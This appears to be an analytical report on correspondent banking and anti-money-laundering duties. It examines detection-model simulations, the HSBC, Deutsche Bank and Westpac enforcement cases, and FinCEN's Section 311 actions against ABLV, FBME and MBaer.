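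Project Hertha measured how much seeing payments across banks would help to find illicit accounts. It simulated a year of British retail payments, with 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, 308 million payments and 2,000 laundering schemes. Each bank could see everything about its own customers. The payment system's operator could see payments between all the banks, but only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and a coded identifier for each party. Each detection model flagged the 1 percent of accounts it scored as riskiest. The table gives the share of illicit accounts each model found.

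| | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns the models had trained on | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New patterns | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All patterns | 44% | 39% | 49% |

Without knowing any customer's name, the payment system found illicit accounts nearly as well as the banks did, which is encouraging for a correspondent. Its scores helped the banks find 12 percent more illicit accounts overall and 26 percent more when the pattern was new. The gain was greatest for schemes spread over many accounts at different banks. But even in the best case, roughly half the accounts the models flagged were innocent. The models flagged about 1 percent of the simulated accounts, the same share that were illicit.

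A correspondent would have a harder job than the simulated payment system. The New York bank sees only the payments that respondents choose to send through it, and it may not see which accounts the money goes to next. Hertha also left out business accounts and covered only one country, while most of the regional bank's payments are for international trade.

The lack of confirmed cases may be a bigger obstacle. Hertha's better models were trained on accounts labelled as illicit or lawful. Models trained without labels, which looked for anything unusual, found 6 percent of illicit accounts instead of 39 percent, and 92 to 95 percent of their alerts were wrong. A New York bank that reports a suspicious payment may never learn whether it was laundering. It knows even less about the payments it didn't question, so it may have few reliable examples to train on.

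An earlier simulation produced much larger gains. In the first phase of Project Aurora, pooling data from 29 simulated institutions in six countries tripled the amount of laundering detected, with up to 80 percent fewer false alarms, according to the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora Phase 2*. The two projects' results are hard to compare because they used different simulated launderers and benchmarks. Hertha's banks already had modern models and full customer data, which left less room for improvement, so its 12 percent is probably the safer guide to what a well-equipped bank would gain.

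Banks can't easily pool real data because they have to protect their customers' privacy. Federated learning partly solves this by having each bank train a shared model on its own payments and share what the model has learned, but not the payments themselves. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026), this raised the average F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of alerts that are correct, from 0.643 to 0.903. However, the test covered payment fraud, which banks can confirm much sooner than laundering because victims complain.

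Two studies of laundering itself help show what banks need to share. *Federated Layer-Wise Exchange for Cross-Client Money Laundering Pattern Detection* (2026) found that models working alone became sharply worse as accounts were divided among more institutions, from three up to 15, while a method that exchanged intermediate results between institutions held nearly steady. Losavio and Fenoglio (2026), in *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering*, divided a synthetic data set among up to 32 institutions. The largest gain came from records the banks already held, because the sending and receiving banks both record a payment between them. Sharing two simple transaction counts for each outside account helped a little more, and sharing more detailed information helped only in some conditions. If that holds for real payments, a correspondent should make better use of its own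 records before trying to negotiate access to those of other banks.

Sharing also works only among banks that take part honestly, and a local bank that profits from a launderer has no reason to help train a model that would detect him.

Tests on real cross-border payments are rarer. In *WeirdFlows*, Capozzi, Vilella and colleagues (2025) searched 80 million international transactions that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo recorded over 15 months. Their method looks for unusual flows through the network and needs no labelled cases. The bank's experts agreed that it picked out suspicious transactions and parties, particularly in connection with EU sanctions imposed after February 2022. The study is closer to a correspondent's position than Hertha is, and its results are more encouraging for methods that work without labels. But the experts were judging what the method had found, so their assessment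 doesn't show how much it missed.

Most other results come from simulated data or from private data that outsiders cannot examine. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) notes that this often makes it impossible to compare results across papers. Simulated launderers also behave as the researchers imagined, while real ones can change their methods once they learn what banks look for.

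### When a flow fits its profile

An alert can show that a flow departs from its profile. A good harvest, a new factory or the loss of the regional bank's other dollar account could explain the April figures, so the New York bank needs more evidence before it can call the payments criminal. Much of that evidence has to come from the regional bank, which is one reason monitoring cannot entirely replace trust in the respondent.

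A flow that matches its profile is weaker evidence that the payments are lawful. The regional bank supplied the forecast and can inflate it if it expects to carry unlawful payments. Wachovia's customers exceeded the volumes they had stated, but shrewder customers would have stated larger volumes. Software that learns from an account's history has a related weakness. If the regional bank has carried criminal money since the first month, the software will treat those payments as normal and may raise an alert when they stop.

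Suppose the trading company is a front that imports machine parts but pays the supplier twice what the parts are worth, so that the owner can move drug money abroad. It pays similar amounts every month and has a genuine invoice and shipping document for each payment. Nothing in the account's volumes, countries, counterparties or formats would look wrong. Someone would have to know the market price of the parts, or who owns both companies, to see what the payments were for.

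Monitoring still limits what such a company can do. It has to keep its payments small and regular enough to look like trade, and if it needs to move $5 million in a hurry, it will probably have to risk detection or find another route. So the New York bank can make laundering through the account slower and more expensive, but to find out whether the steady $20 million a month is clean, the bank would have to learn something about the people who send it.

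## Whether a bank must know its customer's customers

Regulators say the New York bank does not have to investigate the people behind the regional bank's payments. Many bankers believe it does in practice, because authorities have imposed penalties of hundreds of millions of dollars, and sometimes billions, on correspondents whose accounts criminals had used. The settlement papers in three of those cases, against HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Westpac, describe what each bank did wrong, so these cases are a good test of the bankers' view.

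### What regulators have said

In June 2015 FATF said publicly that a correspondent must do due diligence on its respondent but need not do it on the respondent's customers, either when it opens the account or later. Banks welcomed the statement but wanted to know what supervisors would expect of them in practice. In its October 2016 guidance, FATF complained that the term "know your customer's customer" had caused a lot of confusion, and repeated that it had "no expectation, intention or requirement" that correspondents do due diligence on their respondents' customers.

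The US Treasury and four other federal agencies had given much the same answer that August. Their *Joint Fact Sheet on Foreign Correspondent Banking* (2016) states that there is "no general requirement" for American banks to do due diligence on a foreign respondent's customers.

The agencies added, however, that a bank should consider how much information it needs about the respondent's markets and types of customers to assess risk, report suspicious activity and comply with sanctions. The bank may therefore have to ask for more information about the activity behind the respondent's transactions.

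The law firm Vorys objected to this addition in *Foreign Correspondent Banking* (2017), arguing that the agencies seemed to "claw-back" their clear answer in the next sentence, so banks still did not know what they had to do. An article in the National Law Review similarly observed that, to many banks, the addition felt like an expectation to know their customer's customer.

The criticism is only partly fair, because one duty requires far more work than the other. If the regional bank had 50,000 customers, a real duty to know them all would require the New York bank to keep 50,000 current files, plus more for the customers of the nested banks. Under the fact sheet, the New York bank might send the regional bank 200 questions a year about payments it could not explain. But the agencies gave no way to tell whether 200 questions are enough, and a prosecutor reviewing the case five years later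 will know which other payment the bank should have asked about.

The agencies had written that a bank "should consider" how far information about a respondent's customers is "necessary". FFIEC later softened this in its manual for examiners, under which a bank "may consider" how far such information is "useful". The bank may still need to ask about the activity behind a transaction. The change probably helps a bank in a routine examination, but prosecutors and state regulators do not use the manual.

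### The bankers' argument

The case for a duty in practice has four steps:

1. When a respondent's customers turn out to be criminals, the authorities penalise the correspondent that moved their money.
2. The correspondent cannot tell beforehand how much inquiry would have satisfied the authorities.
3. It is therefore safe only if it knows the customers themselves.
4. So the duty exists, whatever regulators say in their guidance.

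FATF acknowledges that the size of penalties and confusion over "know your customer's customer" are among the reasons banks close correspondent accounts. Some of the vagueness in the rules is deliberate, however. FATF declined to draw up a definitive list of high-risk relationships, partly because it feared that banks would apply the list mechanically and drop every respondent on it. Vorys, though critical, concedes that black-and-white tests may not be feasible.

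The first step does not make clear what the authorities penalise. They might punish a correspondent for not knowing who its respondent's customers were, which would enforce the duty that regulators deny. Or they might punish it for failing to examine the respondent or for ignoring warning signs, which are breaches of duties that nobody disputes. One can tell these apart by asking whether the bank could have avoided the charge without opening a file on any of the respondent's customers.

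### HSBC and Mexico

HSBC's American bank held correspondent accounts for other companies in the HSBC group, including HSBC Mexico. From at least 2006 to 2010, its written policy was to do no due diligence on them, although the law makes no exception for a respondent with the same parent. The bank also put Mexico in the lowest of its four risk classes for countries. Its software did not review wires from customers in the two lowest classes unless the bank had rated the customer high risk for another reason. As a result, more than 316,000 wires from HSBC Mexico, worth over $670 billion, passed without automated review between 2006 and May 2009, according to the statement of facts that the U.S. Department of Justice filed in 2012 and HSBC accepted.

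At least $881 million of drug money went through the American bank. Much of it moved through a scheme called the Black Market Peso Exchange:

1. Traffickers smuggled cash from American drug sales into Mexico and deposited it at HSBC Mexico, sometimes in boxes made to fit the tellers' windows.
2. A broker paid the cartel in Colombian pesos, which he got from Colombian businesses that wanted to import goods.
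3. The broker wired the dollars from HSBC Mexico to exporters in New York and elsewhere, who shipped the goods to the Colombian businesses.

From New York, a wire of this kind looked like payment for goods, which it was.

The American bank's staff knew that Mexico was risky. The State Department had named it a jurisdiction of primary concern for money laundering in 2000, FinCEN had warned banks about smuggled cash in April 2006, and the Wachovia investigation became public in April 2008. Weeks after FinCEN's warning, the bank stopped its monthly monitoring of the banknotes it bought from HSBC companies. Between then and the end of 2008, it bought more than $9.4 billion in cash from HSBC Mexico. The bank was also badly short of staff. In March 2008, four employees reviewed 13,000 to 15,000 wire alerts a month, more than 150 each per working day.

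However, the American bank did not know how bad HSBC Mexico's own controls were, although the head office in London did. When HSBC bought the Mexican bank in 2002, HSBC's head of compliance found no recognisable compliance function there. In 2008, Mexican officials told HSBC Mexico's chief executive that they had a recording of a drug lord recommending the bank for laundering. He told London, but nobody explained the problem to the American bank until 2010. The head of compliance later told a colleague in the United States that HSBC did not "air the dirty linen of one affiliate with another".

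A duty to know HSBC Mexico's customers would have achieved little by itself, because HSBC Mexico often didn't know them either. When it audited its dollar accounts in the Cayman Islands in 2006, more than half of those it checked lacked proper customer information, and 15 percent had no documents at all. If an American compliance officer had asked for ten of these files, one or two might have been empty, which would have been reason enough to worry about the whole bank. Ordinary due diligence on the respondent could have raised that concern without any attempt to identify the traffickers.

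Prosecutors charged HSBC with wilfully failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme, wilfully failing to do due diligence on correspondent accounts, and breaking sanctions. They used "due diligence" to mean examining the foreign bank, not its customers.

The settlement would still worry a banker, because the charge concerned HSBC's own failures but the forfeiture matched what other people had done with its accounts. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* states that at least $881 million was laundered and at least $375 million was involved in sanctions violations. HSBC agreed to forfeit exactly the sum of those two minimums, $1.256 billion. It also paid $665 million in civil penalties, according to the Department of Justice, for a total of about $1.9 billion.

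The agreement also lists among HSBC's improvements a monitoring system that lets the bank "look at its customer's customer". The phrase refers to software that reads the names of the sender and recipient on every wire, which is much less than due diligence. Out of context, though, a compliance officer could understandably mistake it for a duty that FATF says banks do not have.

### Deutsche Bank, Danske Estonia and FBME

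Unlike HSBC, which had almost no information about its respondent, Deutsche Bank had a great deal about two of its own. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order Under New York Banking Law §§ 39 and 44* (2020), which Deutsche Bank signed, sets out the facts of its case.

Danske Bank's Estonian branch, a respondent bank, gave its American correspondents false answers about its controls. Between 2007 and 2015, Deutsche Bank cleared more than $267 billion for the branch in about 1.6 million transactions. At least $150 billion of this came from Russia and other former Soviet states.

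Deutsche Bank scored its clients' risk from one to ten and treated eight or more as high. It gave Danske's Estonian branch an eight in 2007, a nine in November 2009 and a ten in September 2010, citing suspicious activity and police inquiries about the branch's customers. In April 2011 it warned the branch that it might close the accounts. In November 2013 a compliance director visited Estonia and wrote in a draft memo that there was a "basis for closure". The draft apparently reached nobody else, and two weeks later the same director argued for keeping the accounts and managing the risk. Deutsche Bank kept them until October 2015, partly because it valued its wider business with Danske.

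JPMorgan had left two years earlier. Fortune (2020) reported that it stopped serving the branch in 2013 because so many of the branch's accounts belonged to clients from outside Estonia. JPMorgan could act on this fact about the customers as a group without investigating them one by one.

The other respondent, FBME, had its headquarters in Cyprus and its licence in Tanzania. It had moved its registration to Tanzania from the Cayman Islands after the Cayman authorities began requiring banks to have a physical presence there. Over the relationship, Deutsche Bank moved more than $618 billion for FBME. From 2008 onwards, it identified 826 suspicious transactions that mentioned FBME.

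In March 2007 Deutsche Bank asked FBME about one of its clients, an offshore company. FBME replied that it had identified the company's owner but could not give the name without breaking Cypriot confidentiality law. Three years later, Deutsche Bank flagged another transaction by the same company and noted that it had asked about it before, but kept FBME's accounts open. The US government later identified the owner as a Russian businessman with ties to a Syrian research centre that developed unconventional weapons. Deutsche Bank ended its relationship with FBME in July 2014, within three days of a US Treasury move to bar FBME from American correspondent accounts.

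Deutsche Bank can be defended on two grounds. The Central Bank of Cyprus had told it in or before 2005 that FBME's controls were excellent, and suspicious transactions were a tiny share of the total. For Danske Estonia, Deutsche Bank found 340 of them, or about one in 4,800. A banker could fairly ask how many would have been too many, and the regulator didn't say. It faulted Deutsche Bank for lacking specific criteria of its own for deciding when to close an account, and for not always having practical procedures to find out whether other foreign banks were using a respondent's account.

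The regulator concluded that Deutsche Bank had done business in an unsafe and unsound manner and had failed to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme. It imposed a $150 million penalty, which also covered the bank's dealings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and did not specify how much was for each. Deutsche Bank had already paid the Federal Reserve $41 million in 2017 over weak controls, particularly in its relationship with Danske Estonia. Examiners later found that the bank had made too little progress, and the Federal Reserve took further action in 2023, according to the law firm Willkie (2023).

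### Westpac

Westpac, one of Australia's largest banks, is a harder case for regulators to defend. It held Australian-dollar accounts for 16 foreign banks and had formal procedures for examining those banks, including the Wolfsberg questionnaire. Between 2013 and 2019 it carried out 48 initial risk assessments and 48 due diligence assessments, and it later admitted that none of them fully complied with the law.

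According to AUSTRAC's *Statement of Agreed Facts and Admissions* (2020), nine of the 16 respondents told Westpac that they let other banks use their accounts, but Westpac's files contained no assessment of how likely this was to cause harm or how serious the harm might be. Westpac often rated a respondent's risk by the country of its parent company, even if the respondent operated elsewhere. It lowered one bank's risk rating from high to medium although regulators had taken new action against that bank.

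Westpac also left some correspondent accounts out of its risk assessments entirely. Several respondents sent it files containing many customers' payments at once, and Westpac made the payments through Australia's domestic system. The service began with government pensions, but one bank later used it for payments from a firm that collected instructions from many customers. Westpac missed the accounts behind this service because it identified correspondent accounts by whether they were on a particular computer system, rather than by what they were used for.

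Westpac managers discussed the need to monitor correspondent accounts in July 2012, but the bank had no suitable system until September 2017. Even then, the system did not check whether a single customer of a foreign bank accounted for an unusually large share of the traffic.

Beach (2020), the judge who decided *AUSTRAC v Westpac*, found that Westpac had not meant to break the law and called its belief that its correspondent checks were adequate "not unreasonable". An outside reviewer had approved the process in 2012. AUSTRAC examined it in 2016 and made seven recommendations, but identified no breach. The judge still considered the failures serious, partly because Westpac had not dealt with the recommendations properly.

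The court ordered Westpac to pay A$1.3 billion for all its breaches together. Most of these had little to do with due diligence on respondents. Westpac had failed to report on time 19.5 million international transfer instructions worth more than A$11 billion, and had not properly monitored 262 of its own customers whose payments fitted patterns of child exploitation. But each of the 96 correspondent breaches carried a maximum penalty of at least A$17 million, so they could in theory have cost Westpac A$1.6 billion if the court had counted them separately.

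### What the authorities punished

| Case | Failure to identify the respondent's customers | Failure to examine the respondent or act on warnings |
|---|---|---|
| HSBC | Not charged, though the forfeiture matched the criminal money | No due diligence on HSBC Mexico, and no automated review of its wires |
| Deutsche Bank and Danske Estonia | Not charged | Kept the accounts for five years after giving the branch the highest risk score |
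| Deutsche Bank and FBME | Criticised for staying after FBME withheld an owner's name | Kept the accounts despite hundreds of suspicious transactions |
| Westpac | Left payers' names out of some reports, but had no duty to investigate the payers | Did not assess nesting that nine respondents had disclosed |

The documents mostly support the regulators. HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Westpac could each have avoided the main correspondent charges by examining respondents properly, monitoring their accounts and acting on what they found. Westpac's correspondent checks broke the law whether or not a criminal had taken advantage of them, which suggests that fines don't simply follow crimes by a respondent's customers. An outside firm reviewed the unreported transfers that had come through foreign banks and one other institution, along with some that Westpac had sent abroad, and Westpac filed only four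 suspicious matter reports as a result.

The FBME case comes closest to supporting the bankers, since the regulator held Deutsche Bank's failure to learn the name of one FBME client's owner against it. The regulator objected that the bank asked a reasonable question, got a refusal and carried on for seven years. It did not expect Deutsche Bank to know the owners of all FBME's clients, and it acknowledged it had not found that the bank was aware of the criminals later linked to FBME.

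The cases also suggest a duty between the two sides' positions. HSBC's new software reads the names on each wire, and AUSTRAC thought Westpac should have noticed if one customer of a foreign bank dominated an account. Authorities evidently expect a correspondent to use any information it can see in the payments about its respondent's customers, and to ask questions when something looks wrong. That is much less than keeping a file on each customer, but more than many people would take "no requirement" to mean.

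Three settlements are limited evidence. The authorities wrote or negotiated the accounts of what went wrong, and they had reason to describe the failures as breaches of duties they already acknowledged. A stronger test would be a case in which a correspondent examined its respondent well, followed up every warning and still paid a large penalty because one of the respondent's customers turned out to be a criminal. None of the three banks fits that description.

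In a similar, more recent case, New York's regulator fined the Finnish bank Nordea $35 million in August 2024, partly for inadequate due diligence on the banks it had correspondent relationships with, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn (2024).

### Whether a bank can know in advance

The second step in the bankers' argument is that nobody can tell how much inquiry is enough. The HSBC and Deutsche Bank cases barely support it. HSBC had no file on a major respondent, which is plainly below any reasonable standard, and Deutsche Bank gave a respondent the worst possible score, so it had already decided that something was wrong. Westpac is much better evidence. A regulator examined its process without identifying a breach, and within four years the bank admitted 96 breaches of the same duty, so it is understandable that other banks feel unsure.

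Knowing its customers' customers protects a bank only if it is prepared to act on what it learns. Deutsche Bank already knew too much to justify keeping the Estonian branch as a client. If it had also held files on the branch's customers, it would have found more shell companies and more unexplained money, and a regulator could have accused it of ignoring those warnings too.

### Rare fines and ordinary mistakes

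The US agencies tried to reassure banks in the 2016 fact sheet. They wrote that about 95 percent of the compliance deficiencies examiners find are corrected without any enforcement action, and that fewer than 5 percent of the sanctions cases the Treasury investigates end in a fine or other public response.

These figures should reassure a bank worried about ordinary mistakes. If an examiner finds 20 incomplete files on respondents, the bank will probably get a letter and a deadline. But the figures offer little reassurance to a bank worried about a penalty like HSBC's, because they count deficiencies and don't include the size of the penalties in the remaining cases.

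If a bank earns $10 million a year from all its foreign respondents and has a one in 200 chance each year of a penalty as large as HSBC's, its expected loss is about $9.6 million a year, nearly everything it earns from the business. The chance could be that high even if examiners settled 99 percent of deficiencies with a letter. Nobody knows the real probability, and it is surely lower for most banks, but a board that cannot estimate it may prefer not to take the risk.

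The agencies made a better argument later in the same document. They wrote that the largest penalties generally involved a sustained pattern of serious violations, and that prosecutors typically bring criminal charges only when they have evidence of wilful wrongdoing. If that is right, a careful bank is much less likely to receive a huge fine than a careless one, and can reduce the risk further by correcting problems that examiners point out. HSBC fits this account well. From 2003 to 2006, its American bank was under a formal agreement with regulators to improve its customer files and its monitoring of transfers. A year after the agreement ended, the bank had fewer anti-money-laundering staff than its own plans required.

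Even so, a large bank can't always be sure that it has been careful. At HSBC, the people who knew about the problems in Mexico were in London, and at Deutsche Bank, the memo recommending closure stayed in draft. A director of either bank could honestly have believed that no serious warning had gone unanswered. A bank that ends a relationship early may also still face questions from prosecutors. In 2020, seven years after JPMorgan cut off Danske's Estonian branch, Fortune reported that the Justice Department was still trying to understand JPMorgan's role.

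The bank also stands to lose far more from one kind of mistake than from the other. If the New York bank keeps the regional bank's account and misses a launderer, it may pay a penalty many times larger than the fees it earned. If it closes the account of an honest regional bank, it loses those fees, while the regional bank, the local bank and the trading company bear most of the harm. Regulators are right that the bank has no duty to know every customer of the regional bank, but even a bank that believes them may decide that closing the account is cheaper than making further inquiries.

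## Cutting a bank off at every remove

Closing a bank's account may not cut it off from dollars. If the New York bank dropped the regional bank, the regional bank could open an account at another foreign bank and send its payments through that bank's US correspondent. ABLV Bank in Latvia still reached the dollar system this way after several US banks closed its accounts. Section 311 of the PATRIOT Act lets the US government block these indirect routes too, by requiring every American bank to keep out a named foreign bank's payments, whoever forwards them.

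### The finding and the five measures

The Secretary of the Treasury holds this power and has delegated it to FinCEN. FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Against ABLV Bank, AS* (2018) explains that the bureau must first find "reasonable grounds" for concluding that a target is of "primary money laundering concern". The target can be a foreign country, a foreign financial institution, a class of transactions involving a foreign country, or a type of account. FinCEN does not have to prove that anyone committed a crime, and it can rely on classified evidence.

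When the target is a bank, FinCEN considers how much criminals use it to launder money, how much legitimate business it does, and whether action under Section 311 would be enough to guard against the danger. It must also consult the Secretary of State and the Attorney General. It can then impose one or more of five special measures on American financial institutions.

| Measure | What it can require of a US bank |
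|---|---|
| First | Keep records and file reports on certain transactions, including who took part |
| Second | Find out who ultimately owns accounts that foreigners hold in the United States |
| Third | Obtain information about the people who use a payable-through account |
| Fourth | Obtain the same information about the foreign bank's customers who use a correspondent account |
| Fifth | Refuse to open or keep a correspondent or payable-through account that involves the target, or do so only on set conditions |

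Before choosing a measure, FinCEN considers whether other countries have acted, what the measure would cost American banks, how much it would harm the payment system and legitimate business, and how it would affect national security and foreign policy.

The first four measures produce information. Because the fifth can block the flow of money, Congress allowed FinCEN to impose it only by regulation, so FinCEN must publish a proposal and consider comments before making a final rule.

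The third and fourth measures come close to a duty to know your customer's customer, which regulators say correspondents do not have. Under either one, a US bank must collect information about each of the foreign bank's customers that is comparable to what it collects from its own customers in the United States. American law therefore does contain this duty, but it applies only when FinCEN imposes it for a particular target.

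FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding MBaer Merchant Bank AG* (2026) considered these measures for a small Swiss bank and rejected them. It argued that shell companies would make them ineffective, because the reported name would hide the real owner, and that the bank might also conceal customer information. If that is right, collecting files on a respondent's customers is least effective for the respondents that most need watching.

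### What FinCEN alleged about ABLV

ABLV was the second-largest bank in Latvia, with about $4.6 billion in assets. It specialised in foreign customers, many of them in Russia and other former Soviet states, and held more non-resident deposits than any other Latvian bank. In February 2018 FinCEN proposed to ban it from US correspondent accounts under the fifth measure.

ABLV rated 90 percent of its customers as high risk. Most of these were shell companies registered in places that keep ownership secret, and FinCEN estimated that ABLV had moved tens of billions of dollars for such companies since 2012. FinCEN acknowledged that foreign customers and shell companies can be lawful, but it accused ABLV's managers of making laundering "a pillar of the bank's business practices". They allegedly designed schemes for customers, supplied high-quality false documents, and bribed Latvian officials who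 threatened the business.

FinCEN gave several examples. Criminals had taken over three Moldovan banks, partly with loans from offshore companies that banked at ABLV, and stolen more than $1 billion. A Ukrainian businessman, Serhiy Kurchenko, had sent billions of dollars through shell companies with accounts at ABLV. The bank had also handled transactions for parties connected to sanctioned North Korean organisations, some of which helped the country buy or export ballistic missiles. Some of these transactions came after ABLV announced a "No Tolerance" policy on North Korea in the summer of 2017.

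According to FinCEN, ABLV frequently failed to answer other banks' questions about its payments, and multiple American institutions had closed its accounts. By early 2018 it had no account at any US bank, but many American banks were still processing its dollar payments, which went through other foreign banks that did have US accounts.

The American banks that closed ABLV's accounts made a reasonable decision, but it may have left them knowing less, because they could no longer question ABLV directly or distinguish its payments from another bank's.

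### How the ban would have reached the nested accounts

Suppose ABLV took the local bank's place in the running example, with a dollar account at the regional bank. The New York bank has no account for ABLV to close, so a simple ban on such accounts would change nothing. FinCEN's proposed rule went further:

1. If the New York bank knew or had reason to believe that the regional bank served ABLV, it would have to notify the regional bank that ABLV could not use the New York account.
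2. It would have to screen payments through all its foreign correspondent accounts for signs of ABLV and take reasonable steps not to process any that involved it.
3. If it learned that ABLV's payments had gone through anyway, it would have to act to prevent this, which could mean closing the regional bank's account.

FinCEN supplied the wording of the notice, including the threat to close the account. The threat matters because the regional bank knows which payments are ABLV's. If it earns $1 million a year from ABLV and would lose $50 million if its New York account were closed, serving ABLV stops being worthwhile once the yearly chance of being caught exceeds 2 percent. The rule works even if the New York bank misses some payments, as long as the regional bank believes it might be caught.

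Under the rule, a US bank would have to keep a record that it had sent the notice, but FinCEN did not require or expect it to get the regional bank to certify that ABLV would have no access. A certification would have been easy to collect. A dishonest respondent could have signed a false one, but the signature might later have supported a fraud charge, as Danske's false answers did.

FinCEN also expected screening to catch only a payment that named ABLV "on its face" as the sender's or recipient's bank, or mentioned it in some other way that a bank's normal software could detect. Banks could use their existing sanctions software. If the regional bank replaced ABLV's name with its own, the payment would probably pass. The notice had a similar gap, since it would go only to respondents that the US bank had some reason to connect with ABLV. If ABLV hid behind a small bank that nested at the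 regional bank, the US bank might not know whom to warn.

The rule would therefore have worked best where the banks in between were honest or afraid of losing their accounts. It was never tested, because ABLV collapsed while the rule was still a proposal.

### What the proposal did on its own

The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 16 February 2018. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and ABLV found it increasingly hard to get dollars. On 23 February the European Central Bank (ECB) determined that ABLV and its Luxembourg subsidiary were failing or likely to fail (*Proposal of Special Measure Against ABLV Bank, AS*, FinCEN's 2024 notice withdrawing the proposal). On the ECB's instructions, the Latvian regulator imposed a moratorium on the bank. ABLV entered liquidation in June, and the ECB withdrew its licence in July. A Luxembourg court later ordered the subsidiary dissolved.

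FinCEN had not predicted this. When it weighed the harm to ABLV's legitimate business, it noted that the bank had accounts in euros, yen, pounds, and Hong Kong and Australian dollars, and wrote that the ban would not prevent lawful business in other currencies. It described the rule fairly but did not account for the effect of announcing it. A depositor who hears that the US government considers a bank a money launderer has good reason to withdraw euros as well as dollars. FinCEN used much the same reasoning about other currencies in two proposals in 2026, although it had seen by then what happened to ABLV.

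Latvia tightened its laws quickly, prohibiting most transactions with shell companies in April 2018 and requiring banks in 2019 to end a relationship with any customer who failed due diligence. The non-resident share of deposits fell steadily, but FinCEN dates the decline from 2016, two years before it acted against ABLV. Latvia's regulator had also been strengthening its rules since 2015. FinCEN's action probably sped up a change already under way.

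Latvian authorities reviewed ABLV's records and found evidence that its owners and senior managers had been complicit in money laundering, as FinCEN had alleged. Prosecutors charged owners and senior managers, but FinCEN's withdrawal notice mentions no convictions. The notice cites a July 2022 report that put the sum in the case at 2.1 billion euros.

FinCEN withdrew the finding and the proposed rule in September 2024, more than six and a half years after issuing them. It said it did so because ABLV no longer operated as a bank, its liquidation was far advanced under government supervision, and Latvia had reformed its laws. It did not say that it had been wrong. No final rule ever required American banks to keep ABLV's payments out.

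### Whether the bank should be heard first

ABLV's collapse illustrates the main objection to Section 311. FinCEN can publish a finding based partly on secret evidence, and the bank may fail before it has a chance to answer. A court can strike down a final rule, but it cannot order depositors to come back. FinCEN never issued a final rule against ABLV, so a court had none to review.

FBME, the Tanzanian-licensed bank that Deutsche Bank kept as a client for years, was able to contest its ban. FinCEN issued its finding and proposed the ban in July 2014. American banks then closed FBME's accounts, and banks elsewhere suspended its dollar accounts, before any rule required them to. FBME sent FinCEN a 28-page comment and six more comments after the deadline, but FinCEN made the ban final in July 2015. FBME sued, and a federal judge in Washington blocked the rule the day before it was due to take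 effect (Cooper, 2015, *FBME BANK LTD. et al v. LEW et al*).

The ruling was a limited win for FBME, because FinCEN's likely mistakes were procedural. The agency had not given FBME the unclassified, unprotected material it relied on, and had not explained why a milder measure would not be enough. Cooper had read both the secret and the public evidence and was not inclined to second-guess FinCEN's view that FBME was a laundering concern. He also held that FinCEN could rely on classified material without showing it to the bank. He left open whether FBME had any constitutional right to due process, because it was unclear whether a foreign bank with so little presence in the United States could claim one.

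FinCEN redid its work and issued a second final rule in March 2016. That September the court rejected FBME's constitutional arguments and treated the remaining flaws in FinCEN's procedure as harmless. But it also found that FinCEN had not properly answered FBME's comments about the agency's use of banks' suspicious activity reports (*FBME Bank Ltd v Mnuchin*, U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2017).

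The reports illustrate why a bank would want to be heard. FinCEN had written that FBME was involved in at least 4,500 suspicious transfers, worth $875 million, between 2006 and 2013. A report records activity that a bank found suspicious but that may be innocent, and the law bars FinCEN from showing it to the target. The total is also hard to judge without a comparison. It would be about 0.14 percent of the $618 billion that Deutsche Bank alone moved for FBME over their relationship. FinCEN could reply that banks miss most laundering, and that FBME's other dealings, such as a customer's deposit from a Hezbollah financier, were bad enough on their own. Even so, it was hard for FBME to dispute transfers it could not identify.

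FinCEN issued a supplement to the rule in December 2016, and the court later upheld the ban, according to Crowell & Moring's *District Court Upholds FinCEN Rule Imposing Special Measures on Tanzanian Bank FBME*. FBME had won an injunction and a second round of rulemaking, but American banks had ended their relationships with it more than a year before the judge first ruled.

FinCEN proposed a ban on Banca Privada d'Andorra in March 2015 and withdrew the proposal about a year later. Members of the Cierco family, who had owned most of the bank, claimed that the Treasury avoided judicial review by publishing the proposal, waiting for foreign governments to act against the bank, and then withdrawing it so that there was nothing left to challenge. According to Courthouse News, a federal judge called the accusations "troubling" in the abstract but did not think they described what had happened,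 and dismissed the case.

ABLV followed the same sequence of notice, collapse and withdrawal, but this does not show that FinCEN planned it. FinCEN took more than six years to withdraw the ABLV proposal, which suggests that it was not trying to get rid of a lawsuit. Long delays are unfair in a different way, because the accusation stays in force while nobody has to defend it. FinCEN's *Special Measures for Jurisdictions, Financial Institutions, or International Transactions* lists April 2013 proposals against two exchange houses, with neither a final rule nor a withdrawal.

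The reply to these objections is that a bank that learned of an investigation in advance could send its customers' funds elsewhere and destroy records before a hearing took place. FinCEN describes the special measures as protective rather than punitive, and the case for acting first is strong when a bank helps pay for North Korean missiles. Some of the evidence also comes from informants or intelligence that the government cannot reveal without losing the source.

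The argument from speed justifies not warning the bank, but it does not explain why nobody outside the government should check the evidence first. Police do not warn the owner before searching a house, but they usually need a judge's approval. A judge could take days rather than months to read FinCEN's secret file before publication, as Cooper did afterwards. The bank still could not answer the accusations at that stage, so the judge would be better at catching weak evidence than misleading evidence.

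The two foreign authorities that examined a bank's own records, Latvia's for ABLV and the Swiss regulator FINMA for MBaer, largely agreed with FinCEN. This suggests that FinCEN chooses its targets with some care. That is less help to the next bank, because a mistaken proposal could start a run as quickly as a correct one.

### MBaer's last appeal

In February 2026, FinCEN accused MBaer Merchant Bank, a Zurich bank with just over 60 employees, of laundering money linked to Venezuelan corruption and to illicit activity by Russians and Iranians. FinCEN identified at least $100 million in illicit transactions since 2019. MBaer had one account at a US bank and at least one indirect route to dollars through another foreign bank, so closing the US account alone would not have cut off its access to dollars.

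FINMA had withdrawn MBaer's licence about three weeks before FinCEN's proposal. According to FINMA (2026), its investigation found that 80 percent of MBaer's business relationships carried increased risks, that the bank repeatedly ignored its own compliance department, and that it carried out transactions for people on sanctions lists. MBaer appealed, and a Swiss court suspended the withdrawal and barred FINMA from announcing it.

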